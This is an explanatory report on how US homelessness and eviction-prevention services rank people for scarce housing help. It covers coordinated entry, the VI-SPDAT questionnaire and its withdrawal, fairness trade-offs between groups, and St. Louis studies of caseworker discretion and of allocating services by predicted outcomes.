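# Machine-learning risk scores in homelessness and eviction-prevention services: barriers to use and effects on who gets help

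## How scarce housing help is shared out

Public agencies that help homeless people have fewer homes, rent grants and caseworkers than they need, so someone has to decide who gets help first. In the United States, more than 580,000 people were homeless on a single night in January 2022, and about 1.5 million use homeless services at some point in a year, according to figures cited in *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023). Caseworkers used to make many of these decisions on their own judgement. Later, many American communities began to rank people with a points questionnaire, and some now use machine learning instead. The software uses patterns in past clients' records to estimate each new person's chance of a bad outcome, such as another spell of homelessness. This estimate is called a risk score. Scores don't increase the number of homes, so moving one person up the queue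 moves someone else down.

### The kinds of help

Pokharel and colleagues list five kinds of help that US federal policy defines, from least to most intensive: prevention, emergency shelter, rapid rehousing, transitional housing and permanent supportive housing. Prevention is cash, rent or legal help for people who may lose their home. Emergency shelter is a temporary bed.

The Congressional Research Service's *HUD's FY2026 Continuum of Care Program Competition* (2026) describes the other three. Rapid rehousing provides help with rent for up to 24 months, and tenants usually meet a case manager once a month. They may stay in the same home afterwards, so the federal government classes it as permanent housing. Transitional housing provides a place to live for up to 24 months, with support services available. The national count still includes its residents as homeless. Permanent supportive housing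 has no time limit. It is for homeless people with a disability, or homeless families in which someone has one, and services must be available to help them live independently.

Permanent supportive housing is the scarcest of the five, partly because few tenants leave. *FY 2026 Continuum of Care Competition and Youth Homelessness Demonstration Program Grants* (2026), a funding notice from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), cites national data in which 13.2% of households left. It also reports that in 2024, 88% of the money from HUD's main homelessness programme went to permanent housing, including rapid rehousing, and 1% went to transitional housing.

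### From first contact to enrolment

People get most of this help through coordinated entry, the single local intake process that assesses homeless people, ranks them and refers them to housing programmes. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, describe this process in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

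A person contacts the county's intake service, or a field unit refers them. Staff ask about the person's current living situation, which must meet a set definition to count as homelessness. An assessment follows, and a formula turns it into a score. If the assessment is an interview, staff can still affect the result, because what clients disclose depends on how much they trust the interviewer and how well the interviewer prompts them.

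Rules mostly determine which programmes a person may enter, based on the score and facts such as veteran status, disability, fleeing domestic abuse or chronic homelessness (long or repeated homelessness combined with a disability). A coordinator then puts eligible people on the waiting lists for suitable housing, and staff must reach each of them every 45 days. Anyone they cannot reach comes off the list, unless that person is in a shelter or enrolled with a street outreach programme. Staff decide how hard to look for someone without a working phone.

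When a housing provider has a free place, it asks the county for a referral from the list and enrols the person. Some people turn the offer down, and others are in hospital or jail when it comes. People who enrol get a case manager and help with housing, but not yet a home. Studies usually measure who gets help by the service rate, the share of assessed people who enrol in a housing programme. This rate includes people who never move in.

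Cheng and colleagues judge that strict eligibility rules leave Allegheny's intake workers little power to change a client's place on the list. Officials who use scores to decide on bail or to screen reports of child maltreatment have considerably more discretion.

### What federal rules require

HUD's main homelessness grants go through roughly 400 local planning bodies called Continuums of Care. As a condition of this funding, a 2012 regulation, 24 CFR part 578, requires each of them to run a centralised or coordinated assessment system, known as coordinated entry. The system must give people an initial, comprehensive assessment of their needs and coordinate intake and referrals, according to *Coordinated Entry Resources*, a guide from the software supplier Bitfocus.

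A HUD notice of January 2017, CPD-17-01, added detail and gave communities a year to comply. According to NAHRO's *HUD Publishes Coordinated Entry Requirements for Homeless Assistance Programs*, a summary by an association of housing officials, HUD intended the notice to help communities put the people most in need first and see where local services fall short. Communities must also document the factors behind their priority decisions and give people a way to appeal. According to Texas Balance of State Continuum of Care's *Agencies Required to Participate in CE* (2025), every housing referral to a project funded by either of HUD's two homelessness grant programmes must go through coordinated entry.

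*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes the minimum that both the United States and Canada require: clear entry points, a standardised assessment, a ranking, and a match to whatever help is available. These requirements don't prescribe a particular tool. Communities have considerable freedom to choose the assessment and the priorities, so a county can replace a questionnaire with a machine-learning score.

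In late 2026, communities still had to run coordinated entry. HUD's June notice requires applicants to meet the 2012 regulation and offers money for new coordinated entry projects. These must earn at least three of four points, one each for being easy to reach, advertising to the households with the highest needs, using a standardised assessment and directing people to housing that fits. But none of the factors in the notice's 200-point review of each community names coordinated entry, so communities have less incentive to run it well than to meet the basic requirement.

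The court dispute is over which programmes get HUD's homelessness funding. HUD set aside $1.3 billion of about $4 billion for new projects, with a preference for transitional housing and support services. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal court threw out the whole funding notice on 7 August 2026, and on 16 September an appeals court let HUD go ahead while it appealed. On 20 November, the district court in Rhode Island struck down the set-aside, along with criteria that penalised programmes for not making services such as drug treatment a condition of housing. HUD can still appeal, Barnett (2026) reports in *Homelessness Agency Shuffles Project List to Include More Housing*. The National Homelessness Law Center, which helped to represent the plaintiffs, says in *Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time* (2026) that at least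 97,000 people would have lost their housing. The ruling does not change the duty to run coordinated entry, but the dispute still matters for risk scores because the benefit of a high score depends on the housing it can lead to.

### Caseworkers' discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with people and have considerable discretion in how they apply policy. Pokharel and colleagues build on his theory and include homelessness caseworkers in this group. These workers depart from official policy partly because they have too little time and information for each case, and partly because their agency's goals are ambiguous or differ from their own. They cope by using rules of thumb for most cases and saving their attention for the hard ones.

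Discretion can help caseworkers respond to signs that a form would miss. For example, a caseworker may notice that a woman who denies any violence at home keeps glancing at the partner beside her. But discretion also lets caseworkers favour clients who are polite, familiar or persistent. If they use it inconsistently, some people lose out on housing for no procedural reason, and a client passed over on a hunch has little basis for an appeal.

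Scores are meant to make decisions more consistent, but in practice some discretion moves to other parts of the process. Moon and colleagues cite earlier interview research in which workers who disagreed with a client's score sometimes reassessed the client to justify the housing match they had in mind. Whether this is good casework or manipulating the system depends on whether the worker was right about the client.

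### Three grounds for priority

Before anyone can build a score, someone has to decide what it should rank people by. In an invented example, one subsidised flat comes free and three people want it. A man of 60 with heart disease sleeps outside and may well die there. A mother in a shelter has a 90% chance of becoming homeless again within two years, and the flat would lower it to 80%. A young man who has just lost his job has a 50% chance of becoming homeless in that time, and the flat would lower it to 10%.

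If the flat goes to the most vulnerable person, meaning the one homelessness would harm most, the older man gets it. If it goes to the person at highest risk of homelessness, the mother gets it. If it goes to the person who would benefit most from the service, the young man gets it, because his risk falls by 40 percentage points and the mother's by 10. This drop is the marginal benefit, which is how much a service lowers a household's risk compared with a lesser service.

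Ranking by vulnerability protects the people with the most to lose, but it can give places to people whose housing prospects the service barely changes. Ranking by risk suits prevention, which aims to find people who are about to lose a home, but a high risk doesn't show that a rent grant would lower it. Ranking by benefit prevents the most homelessness per place, but it can pass over the worst off. Benefit is also by far the hardest of the three to estimate, because nobody observes the same household both with and without the flat.

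Pokharel and colleagues report that before a formula was introduced in St. Louis, caseworkers used their own judgment to weigh people's vulnerability against how much they were expected to benefit. Federal policy has leaned towards vulnerability, but the groups it treats as most vulnerable have changed. HUD's *Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness and Other Vulnerable Homeless Persons* (2014) concerned giving those groups priority for permanent supportive housing. The 2026 notice favours people over 62 and people with physical or developmental disabilities. HUD now argues that many people with other disabilities, including impairment from substance abuse, can recover and support themselves, and that giving them priority for supportive housing fails the most vulnerable.

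### How to read a risk score

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people ask for help with the rent. Without help, 100 of them will become homeless within a year. The agency has 50 grants and gives them to the 50 people with the highest risk scores. Of those 50, 20 would have become homeless without a grant.

The base rate is the share of the whole group who have the outcome, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flagged, here 20 out of 100, or 20%.

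These results are poor in that 30 of the 50 grants go to people who would have kept their homes anyway, and 80 of the 100 people heading for homelessness get none. But the tool reaches 20 of those 100, while 50 grants handed out at random would reach only about five. Recall is low partly because the agency can fund only 50 grants, so even a perfect tool could not get above 50%. With 200 grants, the agency might reach 50 of the 100, which would raise recall to 50% but cut precision to 25%, because more grants would go to people with lower scores.

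Researchers often also report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on how many people the agency can serve. It is the chance that the tool scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. In the invented town there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.75 means that the tool scores the person with the outcome higher in 67,500 of them. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC covers the whole list, a tool that ranks people well in the middle but badly at the top can still get a high AUC, even though an agency with 50 grants uses only the top.

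### Fairness between groups

Now suppose the town is split into two groups of 500. In group A, 70 people will become homeless (a base rate of 14%), and in group B, 30 will (6%). The agency still has 50 grants, 20 of which still reach people who would have become homeless. It might reasonably want both groups to have the same service rate (assuming for now that everyone flagged gets a grant), the same recall and the same precision, but it can achieve any two of these and not all three.

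| What the agency equalises | Grants (A, B) | Grants to people who would become homeless (A, B) | Service rate (A, B) | Recall (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision | 35, 15 | 14, 6 | 7%, 3% | 20%, 20% | 40%, 40% |
| Service rate and recall | 25, 25 | 14, 6 | 5%, 5% | 20%, 20% | 56%, 24% |
| Service rate and precision | 25, 25 | 10, 10 | 5%, 5% | 14%, 33% | 40%, 40% |

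This is because, in any group, service rate × precision = recall × base rate. Both sides equal the share of the group that the tool correctly flagged. If service rate, precision and recall all match across two groups, their base rates must match too, unless the tool never flags anyone correctly. Even a perfect tool with enough grants for everyone at risk would serve 14% of group A and 6% of group B.

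The agency therefore has to choose which rate to equalize, and that choice is a value judgment. Equal service rates give both groups the same number of grants, which looks even-handed, although group A has more than twice the need. Equal recall gives people heading for homelessness the same chance of help in either group. Equal precision means that a grant is equally likely to reach someone who needed it in either group. The base rates also come from agency records, so if those records miss more of the homelessness in one group, that group's risk will look lower than it is.

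Even a score that satisfies everybody on these measures does not guarantee a fair allocation, because other steps also affect who is enrolled. Suppose the agency flags 25 of the 500 people in each group, then loses touch with ten from group A and five from group B before the grants are ready. The service rates become 3% and 4%, though the score has not changed. Something similar happened in Allegheny County. Cheng and colleagues found that the county's machine-learning scores were similarly distributed across racial groups, but found no evidence that the gap in service rates between Black and white clients had narrowed after the county adopted them. They attributed the remaining gap partly to a back-up interview for people with limited records, and partly to group differences in factors that affect eligibility, such as chronic homelessness and veteran status.

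## The VI-SPDAT questionnaire and its withdrawal

The VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) was the most common points-based questionnaire for ranking homeless people in the United States. Its score is a simple total, calculated without a statistical model. It is the first well-documented case of housing being allocated largely by a score, and the developers of later tools used it as the baseline to outperform.

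### Where it came from

*Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns* (Petry, Hill and colleagues, 2021) traces the questionnaire to research on patients of a health programme for homeless people in Boston. The non-profit Community Solutions drew on that research for its Vulnerability Index, a list of signs that a homeless person was at risk of dying early, such as kidney disease, repeated hospital stays or a history of frostbite. In July 2013 it merged the index with a screening form from OrgCode, a consulting firm that already sold training in a longer assessment called the SPDAT.

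When the VI-SPDAT was released, communities were already looking for an assessment because of the 2012 regulation. It was free, needed no training and, from its second version, usually took less than seven minutes. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*, a brief from the National Alliance to End Homelessness (Moses and Oliva, 2022), reports that communities in at least 39 states used it by 2015. OrgCode never knew exactly how many communities used it, because they didn't have to ask permission.

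### How answers become points

The second version, published as OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2015), has 27 questions for single adults, mostly answered yes or no. Interviewers turn the answers into a score from 0 to 17. A score of 0 to 3 leads to no housing help, 4 to 7 to an assessment for rapid rehousing, and 8 or more to an assessment for permanent supportive housing.

A hypothetical 52-year-old woman has lived in her car for 14 months, since she left a violent husband. She has a heart condition but has stopped taking her pills for it because she can't afford them. Four months ago an ambulance took her to an emergency room and the hospital admitted her. She has been back to the emergency room once since. She has a part-time job, owes her last landlord money and sings in a choir.

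| One point for | Her situation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Being 60 or older | 52 | 0 |
| Sleeping mostly somewhere other than a shelter or similar programme | Sleeps in her car | 1 |
| A year or more of homelessness, or four or more episodes | 14 months | 1 |
| Four or more contacts in six months with hospitals, ambulances, crisis services, police or jail | One ambulance ride, two emergency-room visits, one admission | 1 |
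| Being attacked while homeless, or threatening or trying to harm oneself or others | No | 0 |
| Legal trouble | No | 0 |
| Being forced or tricked into things, or taking risks such as selling sex | No | 0 |
| Owing money, or having no income | Owes her landlord | 1 |
| Having no planned activities that bring happiness | Choir | 0 |
| Being unable to meet basic needs such as washing | No | 0 |
| Homelessness caused by a broken or abusive relationship, or by family or friends | Left her husband | 1 |
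| Chronic illness, physical disability, pregnancy or avoiding care | Heart condition | 1 |
| Drinking or drug use that has cost her housing or may do so | No | 0 |
| Mental illness, head injury or learning disability that makes housing hard to keep | No | 0 |
| Scoring on all three of the health items above | No | 0 |
| Not taking medication as prescribed, or selling it | Stopped her pills | 1 |
| Homelessness caused by abuse or other trauma | Violent marriage | 1 |
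| **Total** | | **8** |

Her 8 points put her in the top band. If she preferred not to tell a stranger about the violence and said only that the marriage ended, she would lose a point, and the recommendation would drop to rapid rehousing. The same would happen if she had stayed in her car instead of going back to the emergency room, though she would need a home just as much in either case.

### From points to homes

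OrgCode meant the questionnaire as a quick screen to show who should get the full SPDAT first. The *Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) Version 3 Workbook* (2020) stresses that the tool doesn't determine eligibility. But the 2015 form listed a type of housing beside each score range, and many communities seem to have used the score to put people on waiting lists without doing the full SPDAT.

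Petry and colleagues studied 11,036 single adults in 16 communities who were living outside when assessed and who later left homelessness. Of the 7,534 who moved into permanent supportive housing, 99.5% had scored 8 or more, so the cut-off worked almost as an entry requirement. A high score didn't guarantee a place, though, as 39% of the people who went into rapid rehousing had also scored 8 or more. However, a 2018 study that Petry and colleagues cite found no link in Travis County, Texas, between people's scores and whether they were selected for housing.

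### What the score predicts

An assessment should give roughly the same result when a different worker repeats it, and its results should relate to outcomes that matter. The main test of the VI-SPDAT's consistency is a 2018 study by Brown and colleagues, which Petry and colleagues summarise. It covered 1,495 single adults assessed in one Midwestern community between 2014 and 2016, and compared the results of those who took the questionnaire more than once. Scores and answers were inconsistent over time and between interviewers. People with higher scores returned to homeless services within two years somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

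Petry and colleagues had a much larger sample and did find a link between scores and returns to homelessness. Within a year of leaving homelessness, 32.9% of people who had scored 8 or more had returned to the homelessness system, against 15.1% of those who had scored 4 to 7. After adjustment for age, race, gender, sexual orientation and year of assessment, each extra point raised the odds of returning (the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning) by 19%. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since both found that risk rose with the score and the smaller one could easily have missed a modest effect. The effect probably is modest, because even a model that included the individual answers, demographic details and type of housing explained little of the variation in who returned, with a fit of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

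Return rates also differed greatly by type of housing. Among people who scored exactly 8, 15.8% of those in permanent supportive housing returned within a year, against 48.8% of those in rapid rehousing. This gap of 33 percentage points may not be entirely due to the more intensive support in permanent supportive housing, because caseworkers chose who went where and may have seen differences between clients that the score missed.

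Return rates at neighbouring scores are another reason for caution. In rapid rehousing, 14.4% of people who scored 7 returned, compared with 48.8% of those who scored 8. Rates also jumped between 7 and 8 for people who moved in with family or found their own housing. One extra point shouldn't triple a person's risk, especially where the recommendation changes, so something besides vulnerability probably contributed, such as how staff chose or scored clients near that threshold.

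Cheng and colleagues report that Allegheny County's own 2018 analysis found that VI-SPDAT scores did not significantly predict a return to homeless services. The county later replaced the questionnaire with a machine-learning score. In North Carolina, researchers gave 197 chronically homeless adults the VI-SPDAT alongside established measures of trauma, physical and mental health, and substance use, and found that its scores correlated only weakly with those measures. A 2018 study of the youth version found that its scores did predict which young people would return to homelessness.

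None of these studies tested the score against deaths, the outcome the original index focused on. A questionnaire could be good at identifying people who may die outside even if it poorly predicts who will lose their next home.

### Race and gender

The most influential study of racial gaps in VI-SPDAT scores, *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019), covered four communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State. It found that people of colour scored lower than white people on average and were 32% less likely to get a high score. The Travis County study also found higher scores among white people.

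The social work researcher Courtney Cronley compared VI-SPDAT scores by race and gender among more than 1,300 adults in a mid-sized south-eastern city, and summarises the results in Homeless Hub's *Racial and Gender Bias in the VI-SPDAT* (2021). White women had the highest scores, followed by white men, Black women and Black men. White women scored higher than Black women even though the two groups were about equally likely to say that trauma had made them homeless. One line in the summary links being Black to *higher* scores, which contradicts this ranking and looks like a mistake. Gender did not predict scores on its own or in combination with race, so the study is better evidence of a racial gap than of a gender gap.

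A gap in scores between groups doesn't prove bias, because one group may really be worse off. One check is whether people who gave the same answers fared differently afterwards. In the data from Petry and colleagues, Black and white people with similar answers and the same type of housing had the same odds of returning to homelessness. Women's odds were 17% lower than men's. Native Americans and Alaska Natives had odds 70% higher than white people's, which suggests that the questionnaire misses some of their risk, though the sample included only 117 of them.

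This evidence doesn't show that the VI-SPDAT is free of bias against Black people. Everyone in the sample had already left homelessness, so it leaves out anyone whose low score kept them homeless. OrgCode also supplied the data, on condition that the communities stayed anonymous. In its 2020 workbook, OrgCode denies that its national data show racial bias. It accepts that people of colour did worse in some communities, and lists the tool among the possible causes, along with the way staff used it, flawed policies and systemic racism.

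### Why scores might understate need

Some questions measure the use of services more than the need for them. The invented woman earned a point by going to hospital, but someone equally ill who avoids hospitals would not have. In Cronley's data, white women reported more emergency-room visits and more use of formal health care than Black women. Cronley suggests that Black women may be less likely to use formal care, partly because of a distrust with deep historical roots, but she did not test this.

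The questionnaire also relies on people incriminating themselves to a stranger. The 2015 form asks for a Social Security number near the start, then whether the person sells sex, runs drugs or shares needles, and ends with a request to take their picture. People may refuse any question, but a refusal earns no point on nearly all of them. Santa Clara County's *Vulnerability Index*, a Californian version of the script, includes a warning that dishonest answers could keep a person out of a programme. White women in Cronley's study were more likely than Black women to report risky behaviour such as survival sex, which may reflect willingness to disclose as much as actual behaviour.

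In interviews reported in *Racial Equity Demands Bespoke Homeless Assessments*, some managers of homeless services gave similar explanations, pointing to mistrust of institutions in communities of colour and to people's efforts to avoid stigma. Others said that the criticism didn't fit their community because its racial make-up was different. Frontline workers who spoke to other researchers also worried about low scores for recent immigrants, LGBTQ people and people fleeing domestic violence.

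### Working around the score

Brown and colleagues suggested three reasons why the same person's score changed so much: interviewers lacked training, clients gave answers they thought would sound acceptable, and staff misreported scores to help clients get housing. Neither the study nor a database can show which reason explains a change. If a caseworker reassesses the invented woman after a month and her score rises from 7 to 8, the record looks the same whether she now trusts him enough to mention the violence or he coached her to exaggerate.

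Some staff openly overrode VI-SPDAT scores. In Los Angeles, according to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), the caseworker and the person who matches clients to housing could decide at a case conference that a score misstated someone's vulnerability. In *Making BIPOC Lives Matter*, Grainger and Gaede (2023) interviewed 35 people from 28 homeless systems and found managers resisting practices that disadvantaged Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. Such adjustments help only clients whose workers are willing to make them.

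### The withdrawal

The study by Wilkey and colleagues came out in October 2019. Building Changes, the Seattle charity that paid for it, urged communities to reconsider the VI-SPDAT, and some soon did. On 3 March 2020 the coordinated entry committees of Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis, voted to drop the questionnaire. Hennepin County (2020) cited the study along with complaints from the community and from its own assessors.

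OrgCode first tried to fix the questionnaire. In May 2020 it released a third version, which it had tested with almost 800 homeless people in ten communities. This version split up questions that had combined several ideas, and OrgCode had consulted Indigenous people and leaders on its wording. Seven months later, OrgCode announced that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT but keep the longer SPDAT. It wanted to do this gradually, over a year or two, because the questionnaire was built into so many databases and intake processes that the system might "come to a grinding halt", according to OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right*.

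Moses and Oliva report OrgCode's reasons for withdrawing the VI-SPDAT. Some communities allocated housing by the score alone, some had no proper training, and the argument about the tool was distracting people from ending homelessness. These are mostly complaints about misuse. Cronley blames the questions themselves, which she says reflect the death risks of people, mostly men, living outside in cold places, and she argues that revising them would not be enough. If misuse was the main problem, a new score needs better training and rules for its use, but if the questions were, communities need different information about people.

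### What came after

Moses and Oliva advise communities to keep what worked, especially a standard process. They also want communities to base their definition of vulnerability on research, test tools before launch, account for differences between groups, and constantly re-evaluate. Cronley points to the existing DESC Vulnerability Assessment Tool, which the University of Washington had checked for reliability and validity.

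Communities responded to the withdrawal in different ways. Rural and smaller Oregon communities that plan together built their own questionnaire in 2022, and Portland State University's *Coordinated Entry Tool Assessment* describes a project to check it for disparities. Many other communities adopted the Housing Prioritization Tool. Few studies had examined that tool's effects by race and gender when Fackler, Joseph-McCatty and colleagues (2026) presented an analysis of them in January 2026.

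Replacing the interview with administrative records, as Allegheny County mostly did, spares people the intrusive questions. But records also reflect who came into contact with services, so the change does not by itself solve the problem of service use. Pokharel and colleagues built a version of the VI-SPDAT from St. Louis service records to compare with caseworkers' decisions, and it gives a point to people who received mental health or disability services.

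The VI-SPDAT has stayed in use longer than its makers planned. King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, dropped it in February 2022, partly because residents complained that it was invasive and traumatising, according to Bitfocus' *King County HMIS News* (2022). But according to Bitfocus's help page on the VI-SPDAT, communities that use its software can keep and edit their own copies, and Santa Clara County's *Índice de vulnerabilidad* (2025), a Spanish version of the county's form, dates from June 2025. Los Angeles no longer ranks people strictly by score. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), the score now helps determine who is eligible, and the city has moved to a revised questionnaire meant to measure vulnerability more accurately.

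## St. Louis: caseworkers' own judgement and what predictions would have changed

There is unusually detailed evidence from St. Louis, Missouri, on how well caseworkers choose without a risk score. Staff there had no formula for ranking people between 2007 and 2014. Researchers have used the city's records from those years to work out how staff made their decisions, and to estimate how many households would have avoided another spell of homelessness if a model had assigned the services instead. All of this work looks back at past cases, so it did not affect who got help.

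### What the records contain

The data come from the Homeless Management Information System (HMIS), the local database of people who use homelessness services. Staff at 75 agencies entered each household's details and the services it received. The records also include every call to St. Louis's central telephone hotline for housing help.

The hotline calls matter because most communities can't tell who asks for help again and fails to get it. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, counted a household as returning if it asked for help within two years of leaving the system, whether or not it got any. Of 13,940 households, 3,987 (28.6%) returned. Almost half of those had called the hotline but had no new place by the end of the two years. About 83% of the household heads were African American and 66% were women.

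### Short rules and consistent staff

Pokharel and colleagues started from the theory that overworked staff handle most cases by rule of thumb. If so, a few simple questions should reproduce most of their decisions. For each service, the researchers trained a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions such as whether a household's income is below a certain amount. Each tree was limited to four questions per household. The algorithm built the questions from 34 recorded facts about each household, using 70% of the cases, and the researchers tested the trees on the rest.

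The tree for transitional housing had an AUC of 0.87 and the tree for emergency shelter had an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Under the main rules, men heading a household tended to get transitional housing if they had no more than about $667 a month and had either called the hotline before or were under 23. Women heading a household tended to get it if they were under 19. Women who had called the hotline with some urgency, measured by the number of calls relative to the waiting time, went to shelter unless they had more than $1,826 a month and came from an unsubsidised rented home. Pokharel and colleagues think men may have had priority for transitional housing because of problems such as addiction, disability and mental illness.

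The researchers then tried a more powerful method, gradient-boosted trees, which adds up many small trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. Its AUC was 0.95 for shelter and 0.94 for transitional housing. So decisions followed patterns in the recorded facts even where the short rules failed. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that caseworkers were consistent, usually giving similar services to households with similar records.

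### Exceptions to the rules

Pokharel and colleagues counted a decision as discretionary if the short trees predicted it incorrectly, which happened in 3,065 of 12,546 decisions, or nearly a quarter. They then focused on the exceptions involving shelter and transitional housing, the two services that differed most clearly in intensity. The trees predicted shelter for 688 households that got transitional housing, and transitional housing for 749 that got shelter.

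The researchers calculated two numbers for each household. Vulnerability was its score on the researchers' records-based version of the VI-SPDAT, which gave points for things like chronic homelessness, coming from prison or having a chronic illness. Marginal benefit was its estimated chance of returning after shelter minus its estimated chance of returning after transitional housing.

To check whether caseworkers had picked these households at random, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of 688 from all the households that the trees predicted would get shelter. They compared these groups' averages with those of the 688 households that moved up to transitional housing. For the 749 that moved down, they drew random groups of 749 from the households that the trees predicted would get transitional housing.

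Both sets of exceptions were less vulnerable than the random groups, so staff seem to have kept to the usual decision for the most vulnerable households. The 688 households that moved up also stood to benefit more from transitional housing than the random groups. For the 749 that moved down, the average benefit was at the 34th percentile of the random groups, well within what chance would produce. Pokharel and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of skilled judgement, since caseworkers had no access to predictions.

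The results support this reading for the households that moved up but not for those that moved down. If a caseworker has to refuse someone transitional housing, refusing the household with the least to gain from it prevents the most homelessness. The 749 households had about as much to gain as households picked at random, so staff did about as well with these refusals as random selection would have.

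### Rules that look like discretion

A placement that departs from the short trees may follow a rule the trees leave out, rather than a caseworker's discretion. Suppose a transitional programme takes only men who have just finished drug treatment. Staff follow this rule every time, but a tree with four questions may not include it, and each of these placements would then count as an exception. The high AUC of the boosted trees makes this more plausible, because it suggests that many exceptions followed some pattern in the records. That pattern could come from a more complicated rule as easily as from shared professional judgement.

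Some exceptions may also have been due to luck. Kube and colleagues report that providers in these years served eligible households first come, first served. A household with the usual profile for transitional housing might have gone to shelter because no place was free the week it called, whatever its caseworker thought. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same definition of discretion, acknowledges that no rule manual existed in this period and treats the trees as a guide to what a typical caseworker would have done. On that reading, an exception is an unusual decision whose reason is unknown.

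One of the 34 facts, the household's wait between its first hotline call and its placement, could have made staff look more predictable than they were. Nobody knows the length of this wait until the placement happens. If transitional places took longer to come free, a long wait would help a model identify which households got one without explaining why they did.

The benefits are also a problem because a model estimated them from the outcomes of similar households. If caseworkers gave transitional places to people who seemed determined to keep a home, the estimated benefit of transitional housing would include the effect of their determination, which the database doesn't record. The model would predict large benefits for households like them, and the caseworkers would seem to have chosen the households that the service helped most.

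Finally, the finding is evidence that caseworkers' decisions weren't arbitrary, but those decisions could still have been biased. If staff had refused transitional housing to every woman over 19, for example, a model could have predicted those refusals perfectly. Pokharel and colleagues did not test whether caseworkers made exceptions more often for one race or gender than another.

### Two households and one place

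Caseworkers in this period had conflicting aims. They were often expected under federal guidelines to put vulnerable people first, while their agencies' evaluations and funding depended on how many households stayed out of homelessness. In an invented example, two households need the one free transitional place, and whichever misses out goes to shelter.

| Household | Chance of return after shelter | Chance of return after transitional housing | Marginal benefit |
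|---|---|---|---|
| A, a man of 50 with a long addiction | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| B, a woman of 24 who has lost her job | 45% | 20% | 25 points |

If vulnerability means the risk of returning with only basic help, the vulnerability rule gives the place to A, while the benefit rule gives it to B. The expected number of returns is 0.75 + 0.45 = 1.20 if A gets transitional housing and 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 if B does. Over 100 such pairs, the benefit rule would be expected to result in 20 fewer returns than the vulnerability rule, but all 100 people in A's position would miss out on transitional housing despite facing the higher risk.

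The case for B also depends on the estimates. If her real chance of returning after transitional housing were 40%, her benefit would be 5 points, the same as A's. Either choice would then lead to 1.20 expected returns, so the agency could help the more vulnerable person without increasing the total.

### Assigning services by predicted outcome

In *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (2019), Kube, Das and Fowler used a three-step method to apply the benefit rule to a whole city's services at once.

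1. A model estimates each household's chance of returning under each of four services: prevention, shelter, rapid rehousing and transitional housing. It learns from past households' characteristics, services and outcomes. To get the estimates for services a household did not receive, the researchers change the service and leave everything else as it was.
2. For each week, they count how many households really entered each service and treat that number as its capacity.
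3. An optimisation program then gives every household exactly one service, stays within the week's capacity and finds the combination with the fewest predicted returns.

The third step assigns services to all households together, so a household doesn't always get the service that is best for it. If transitional housing would suit two households but one of them would do almost as well in rapid rehousing, that household goes to rapid rehousing.

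The analysis covered 5,095 households that entered the system over 166 weeks between 2009 and 2012. The model predicted 2,227 returns under the services households actually received, close to the 2,193 that occurred. Under the best assignment of services, it predicted 1,624 returns, or 27% fewer.

In their 2023 version, Kube and colleagues found a much smaller gain. Among 10,043 households, predicted returns fell by 244 (8.5%), from 2,855 to 2,611. The paper reports a 5.57% reduction because it compares the new prediction with the 2,765 returns that occurred. Comparing two predictions is fairer, since any general error in the model affects both.

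One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the earlier version could assign prevention to people who had no home to keep. Prevention had seemed by far the most effective service, lowering the risk of return by an average of 11.55 points compared with the others. After talking to their community partner, the researchers barred prevention for households whose circumstances ruled it out. The newer data also had three times as many prevention cases, so this rule may not explain the whole difference.

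Even the 8.5% is probably too high. The program chooses the assignment with the fewest predicted returns, so it tends to favour households whose benefit the model has overestimated, and the researchers measured the gain with those same predictions. The model was also only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.75, and it flagged only 34% of the households that returned. Its predicted total was almost exactly right, but that only checks the predictions for services households received, and the gain depends on the predictions for services they didn't receive.

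Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* that the St. Louis method needs frequent re-optimisation and ignores how long people wait. They propose sorting people into queues by how much they would benefit from each service, and deciding in advance which services each queue can get. Each place would then go to whoever has waited longest in the queues eligible for it. Using records of homeless young people, they estimated that this would keep waits as short as a first-come, first-served system does, and raise the rate of exit from homelessness by 7% for Black people and 15% for those under 17.

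### Who would have lost

In the 2023 study by Kube and colleagues, the best assignment lowered predicted risk for 35% of households, left it unchanged for 44% and raised it for 21%. When no household's risk could rise by more than 5 points, predicted returns went up from 2,611 to 2,644, so the assignment kept 211 of the 244 avoided returns. Predicted risk still rose for about 17% of households, mostly by very little.

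In the invented example, this limit would let a system move the place from A to B, because A's risk would rise by exactly 5 points. A limit of 4 points would block the move.

The same limit had reduced the benefit far more in the 2019 version. Kube and colleagues found then that the best assignment raised the risk for a third of households, and that applying the limit eliminated 280 of the 603 avoided returns. Both versions measure harm relative to the service each household originally got, so the limit protects people who got a good place by luck or favour as much as those who got it because they needed it.

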